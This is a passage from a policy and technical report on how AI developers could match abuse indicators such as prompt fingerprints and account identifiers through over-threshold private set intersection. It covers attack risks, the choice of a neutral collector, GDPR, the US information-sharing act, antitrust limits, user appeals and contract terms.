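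Someone can still check a guess about which prompt a fingerprint came from, even though the random flipping protects each individual bit. A rival that suspects a certain prompt can compute its noise-free fingerprint and compare the two. They will differ in about 92 of the 768 bits if the guess is right and in about 384 if the prompt is unrelated. These counts vary randomly by only around 10 to 14 bits, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

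Over-threshold PSI protects prompts better than broadcasting fingerprints does, because nobody receives a readable fingerprint, and a developer that gets a match already has a similar prompt.

This protection depends on the key. With 24-bit codes and 100 sets of positions, there are only about 1.7 billion possible items, fewer than the number of IPv4 addresses. In the non-interactive deployment, a developer colluding with the collector could test them all in seconds. Each bit of a fingerprint appears in about three codes on average, so the colluders could try to piece whole fingerprints together and then recover the text. MinHash codes are harder to guess because each one depends on ten phrases from the prompt. To test a code, the colluders would need something close to the original text.

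### Agreeing on one embedding model

Developers can compare fingerprints only if they all use the same embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes tested models that produce lists of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers, and lists of different lengths can't be matched bit by bit. Even when two models produce lists of the same length, the numbers in the same position are usually unrelated. The developers would also need to use the same software to remove personal data, since a different placeholder can change the embedding.

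Gill and colleagues tested an open model, ModernBERT, and one that OpenAI offers as an online service. Competitors would have to choose a model that each can run on its own computers. If they used OpenAI's service, the other five developers would send OpenAI every suspicious prompt in readable form, which the protocol is meant to prevent.

But a shared embedding model makes reconstruction easier. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it reviews require access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Every participant would have the model and could use it to produce any number of pairs. MinHash avoids this problem too, because the developers need only agree on how to split the text and which hash functions to use.

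### Harmless prompts that spread widely

A shared prompt is weaker evidence against a person than a shared payment card. When someone posts a new jailbreak online, thousands of curious people may try it on several chatbots. Safety researchers run public collections of attack prompts against many models, and students paste the same exam questions into chatbots. BinaryShield's tests don't show how often such prompts would cast suspicion on innocent people, because the harmless pairs in those tests were unrelated prompts.

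Raising the threshold wouldn't help, since a popular prompt soon reaches all six developers. If developers enter only flagged prompts, they exclude most homework questions but not a famous jailbreak, which every developer's filters should flag.

Before each run, the developers could compare their lists with public collections of jailbreaks and test questions and remove anything similar. Each developer can do this on its own computers, so it could use full embeddings and also catch paraphrases. The developers could also enter a prompt only if it came from a group of accounts that already looked coordinated. They would then enter a template that 200 new accounts sent in the same week, but not a jailbreak that one person found on a forum and tried.

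## Who could act as collector, and what the law requires

Somebody has to run the collector, whether the developers match payment cards or prompts. The security proofs all assume that certain parties don't collude, but no proof can show whether a particular organisation will. The developers have to judge that from who pays the organisation, who can order it to hand over data, and how much it would lose by cheating.

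### The Canadian example

CANARIE is the closest existing model for a collector. It is a non-profit, funded mostly by the Canadian government, that connects more than 700 research and education institutions and doesn't compete with them for students or grants. Arpaci and colleagues see it as the kind of neutral, semi-trusted party that the non-interactive deployment needs.

Even so, the institutions in CANARIE's intrusion-detection programme were still sending it readable logs when the paper appeared in May 2026. Arpaci and colleagues add that companies that monitor security for other firms commonly work this way too. CANARIE therefore shows that many organisations will accept a neutral operator, but not how well the protocol works in daily use. AI developers would be among the first to use it that way.

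They also have no CANARIE of their own. They compete directly, and no public network operator already serves them all.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Who funds it | Who could compel it to hand over data | Existing work with the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The developers | US courts and agencies | Runs their sharing channel |
| Sector information-sharing centre | Its member companies | Courts where it is based | Depends on the centre |
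| Government AI institute | Taxpayers | Its own government | Tests their models |
| University or research network | Mostly public money, some from industry | Courts where it is based | Research projects |
| Cloud company | Its customers, often including the developers | Courts, sometimes even for data stored abroad | Hosts their models |
| A developer, with key holders added | Itself | Courts where it is based | Is one of them |

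The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest, because all six developers already share information through it under a signed agreement. But its budget comes from the companies whose secrets it would have to keep from one another, so its staff might find it hard to refuse a request from a large member. The Forum also plans to explore sharing information with governments, so the developers would need to settle before the first run whether that could ever include the collector's tables.

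A sector centre would depend less on any one developer. The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence, and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's centre, both have many members outside AI. Both are used to handling sensitive reports from competitors, though running a collector would be new to them. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud et al., 2022) cites research suggesting that people share more willingly when a system is decentralised, protects privacy and is governed jointly by public and private bodies. A centre with some public members on its board would fit that description better than a group of six companies.

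Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't need the developers' money. But if one held the tables, its government might be able to obtain the key with a single order to one developer and then read every list. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government clearinghouse for reports about dangerous abilities of AI models. Unlike those reports, the collector's tables concern people, many of them foreigners and some of them innocent.

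O'Brien and colleagues also suggested that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University could help develop a common language for such reports. The institute has decades of experience coordinating the disclosure of software flaws among rival companies. But the US defence department sponsors it, so it is less independent of government than its university affiliation suggests. Other universities may depend on AI companies for research grants or computing time.

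Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the obvious cloud companies, would all be participants. In the non-interactive deployment they would have the shared key, so none of them could act as collector. A cloud company outside the group would not have the key, but it might still want the developers as customers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US courts can also order an American company to produce data it stores abroad.

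### What the developers' financial ties imply

By the end of 2025, investments linked all of the six developers except Meta. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had already committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google held about 14% of it, according to court filings that the New York Times reported in March 2025. New funding rounds change the size of these stakes.

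A minority stake may give two companies a reason to help each other, even though it doesn't entitle an investor to read a company's abuse logs. If the threshold is three, two colluders can test whether any other developer has flagged an item. The developers should disclose such ties and forbid linked companies to prepare their lists together.

Cloud contracts pose a more practical risk. OpenAI rents computers from Microsoft and Amazon, among others, and Anthropic uses the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the Forum rented the collector's server from Microsoft, the tables would be in Microsoft's data centre while another Microsoft team held the shared key. Microsoft would then have everything it needed for a guessing attack, without anyone at the Forum having colluded. The collector should therefore run on its own machines or on those of a provider outside the group.

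Key holders face the same problem. A few cloud companies might host all six key parts, which would make the parts less independent than they seem. A developer that wants to rely only on itself has to keep its part on hardware it controls.

### Which collector to choose

For short lists, the best choice is the Forum as collector with all six developers as key holders. Even if the Forum colluded with five of its members, they couldn't test unlimited guesses against the sixth's list. The Forum would learn only which developers share matches, which it would need to know anyway to put those developers in touch.

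Key holders also make the collector less attractive to a court or an intelligence agency, because an order to the collector alone produces unreadable tables. To read the tables, the authorities would need to obtain all six key parts before the developers delete them. A court could order the developers in advance, perhaps secretly, to keep their parts. The developers might therefore add a seventh key holder in another country, so that the authorities would need help from a second legal system.

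Long lists are harder because key holders add so much traffic. If the developers used the non-interactive deployment instead, leaking the shared key to the collector even once would expose every list, and the Forum's closeness to its members would become a serious weakness. A non-profit outside the industry would be safer, ideally with several years of funding paid in advance so that no developer could threaten its budget.

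If the scheme uses key holders, a developer could also act as collector. But the collector sees the pattern of matches, and there is little reason to show that to a competitor while the Forum is available.

### How far MISP and CIRCL have come

After a match, the holders need a way to exchange readable evidence, and MISP already provides one. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, leads MISP's development and has also worked on ways to compare indicators without disclosing them.

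*Sharing Information and Intelligence without Disclosing It* (Dulaunoy and Huynen, 2024) presented CIRCL's private search sets. A private search set is a file, typically a Bloom filter, that lets its recipient check whether an item is on a list without being able to read the list directly. CIRCL had published a four-page first version of the format and a small software library. MISP could export financial details and other sensitive indicators in this form.

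A private search set works well for long, unpredictable items, such as the addresses of hidden websites. It protects IP addresses poorly because the recipient can guess them offline. It also has no threshold, so the recipient can find items that only the sender holds.

CIRCL was planning a database for MISP 3 that would be closer to what the developers need, using private set intersection to find links between organisations' records. In 2024 it was still listed as future work. CIRCL had reason to be careful, since a 2017 MISP project had shown that computing jointly on several parties' private data was complex and resource-intensive.

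Academic prototypes have gone further. Preuveneers and Joosen, in *Privacy-Preserving Correlation of Cross-Organizational Cyber Threat Intelligence with Private Graph Intersections*, built two-party private set intersection into MISP and compared it with a version in which a third party finds the common items. The second version needed less computation, but each organisation had to assume that the third party would not collude with the other. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues used encrypted data from several MISP databases to count types of malware and predict threat levels, which answers questions about trends but doesn't identify a shared customer.

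None of these systems offers threshold matching. The developers could use MISP for the exchange after a match, but they would have to add the matching themselves.

### Whether the collector handles personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to American companies that serve people in the EU, most indicators are personal data for the developer that holds them. It is less clear whether they are also personal data for the collector, because the collector sees only numbers it can't read.

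The EU's highest court dealt with a similar question in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that it was sharing comments with Deloitte.

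The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone. It may not be personal for a recipient if the coding effectively prevents that recipient from identifying people. This depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The Court sent the case back to a lower court without finally settling the dispute.

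The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the same approach to the GDPR in draft guidelines. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. Applied to over-threshold PSI, this would probably give the following results:

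| Party | What it has | Personal data for that party? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own list and the shares it made | Yes |
| Outside collector without the key | Tables of shares | Probably not |
| Key holder | Blinded requests | Probably not |
| Developer acting as collector | Tables, and its own list | Yes, at least for its own matched items |
| Company warned after a match | A readable indicator | Yes |

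The second row depends on the collector having no realistic way to get the key. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the Court held that a website's operator may hold personal data even if an internet provider has the information needed to identify a visitor, provided the operator has legal means to obtain it. A collector that could demand the key from a developer would be in a similar position. The legal argument and the security would therefore both be stronger if a contract forbade such demands and developers promptly deleted the key.

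The answer could still change. The law firm SKW Schwarz reported that the consultation on the draft guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, and that EU lawmakers were also discussing the definition of personal data.

A favourable answer would help the collector more than the developers. The Court held that the SRB's duty to inform people had to be judged from the SRB's own point of view at the time it collected their data, so the duty applied whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. By the same reasoning, a developer should tell its users in its privacy notice that it may send encoded identifiers to a collector.

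### Why hiding the data is not enough

The developers also need a lawful basis for adding someone to a list. Under the GDPR, the most likely basis is legitimate interest, which requires them to weigh their reasons against the person's rights. Network security and fraud prevention count as legitimate interests under the regulation's introductory text, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary.

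Over-threshold PSI helps developers meet that condition, because it keeps the identifiers of unmatched people unreadable to everyone except the developers that already had them. Its availability may also make it harder to justify sending complete lists in plaintext, since a regulator could ask why the developers didn't use the less intrusive method.

But developers still need a reason to suspect anyone they list, and the protocol can't provide one. It is easy to justify listing an account that sent malware to a hospital, but harder to justify listing a customer who only asked odd questions about viruses, even if nobody else ever reads the entry. Developers must also be careful with lists of suspected criminals, because the GDPR restricts how private organisations may process data about criminal offences.

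### The US information-sharing law

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", or signs of cyberattacks, with each other despite other laws that might prevent it. This permission is in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Another section, *Protection from liability*, requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules.

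Some of these rules suit threshold matching well. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat. A recipient must also follow any lawful limits the sender places on an indicator, which gives legal weight to a contract's limits on use.

But the Act covers only part of what developers might want to match. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised action that may harm the security of an information system or the data on it. Phishing and the use of stolen access keys fit this definition, but a romance scam that doesn't involve hacking probably doesn't. The definition also excludes actions that violate only consumer terms of service, which could leave out many banned accounts.

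Distillation is a borderline case. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. Until then, the developers could run the protocol separately for cyberattacks and other abuse, so that doubts about one list don't affect the other.

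The Act may expire before it can help. Its original term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and a new law restored it four days later, as Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) describes. The latest extension ends on December 11, 2026.

In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the Act. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill included one and the Senate version did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, refuses to support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech. Starks notes that a possible change in the committee's leadership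 could improve the Act's chances in 2027. The Act could lapse again before then.

If the Act lapsed, companies would lose its special protections and have to rely on ordinary privacy and antitrust law, though some sharing would still be legal. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in existing exchanges, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. Threshold matching between AI developers would be a new exchange, so its contract should state whether runs continue if the Act lapses.

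### Antitrust limits on joint action

The Act also protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes. But under another section of the U.S. Code, the Act does not permit boycotts, market allocation, or exchanges of prices or customer lists.

If six developers compared all their customers, the exchange would look uncomfortably like a swap of customer lists, even though the protocol reveals only the overlaps. The developers can reduce this risk by entering only suspects. The collector should also keep its rows of zeros and ones away from the developers' sales and strategy teams, because the pattern could show which companies compete for the same customers.

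An agreement to ban everyone who matches would be legally riskier. Competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer can face a boycott claim, particularly if the customer is a reseller or a rival AI laboratory. Using the system against distillation is therefore the most sensitive case, because the developers would be acting together against their competitors. They can share evidence that an account took part in an attack, but each should decide alone whether to close the account. The US exemption gives no protection under European competition law.

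### What a matched user should be able to do

Independent decisions also protect users. In the earlier example with shared mistakes, 1,000 of the 4,125 people who matched were innocent. Automatic bans would have locked each of them out of three AI services at once, and a freelance programmer could lose work as a result.

The GDPR gives people certain protections when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, including the right to contest it and have a human review it. Whether losing an AI account is serious enough may depend on how the person uses it. It would be simpler for developers to review every match by hand before they restrict an account, wherever the customer lives.

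A banned customer also needs to know what to challenge. The developer could tell the customer which identifier was involved and that information from other companies contributed to the decision. It could delay this explanation if giving it would warn a criminal during an investigation, but it shouldn't be able to delay it forever.

The collector can't handle these appeals because it can't look up a person in its tables, so each developer would have to accept complaints about its own decisions. A developer that clears a customer should remove the identifier from its list and tell the other developers that hold it why. The collector would have to pass on this correction, because the protocol doesn't reveal to a developer which others hold the identifier. Without the correction, the customer might win an appeal at one company and remain banned at two others because of the same mistake.

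### Terms for a contract

The contract should begin by stating a narrow purpose, listing the kinds of abuse that justify an entry and forbidding use of the results for sales, pricing or hiring. The Forum's members already accept similar limits on shared information. The contract should also bind the collector, which could otherwise use months of rows to work out which developers' abuse problems are growing.

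The contract should also set deadlines for deleting each run's keys and tables. The collector could keep the rows and match positions for perhaps 90 days, in case the holders disagree about an entry. Requiring every party to sign a statement that it had deleted its data would make a false claim easier to punish.

Parties should also have to report any breach or legal demand for keys or tables, unless a court forbids it. If one developer loses a shared key, the others need to know before they start another run.

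An outside auditor could compare samples of each list with the underlying case records and check who has accessed the collector's server. The auditor would see some suspects' details, so it should not do other work for any of the developers. It should also be able to inspect the collector without warning.

Penalties for collusion are harder to set. When discovery is unlikely, only a very large penalty deters cheating, and American and English courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the harm. Better audits would allow a smaller penalty. At a 20% chance of discovery, a penalty above four times the gain from colluding is enough. The contract could also exclude a company that colludes, which would then lose the warnings everyone else still receives.
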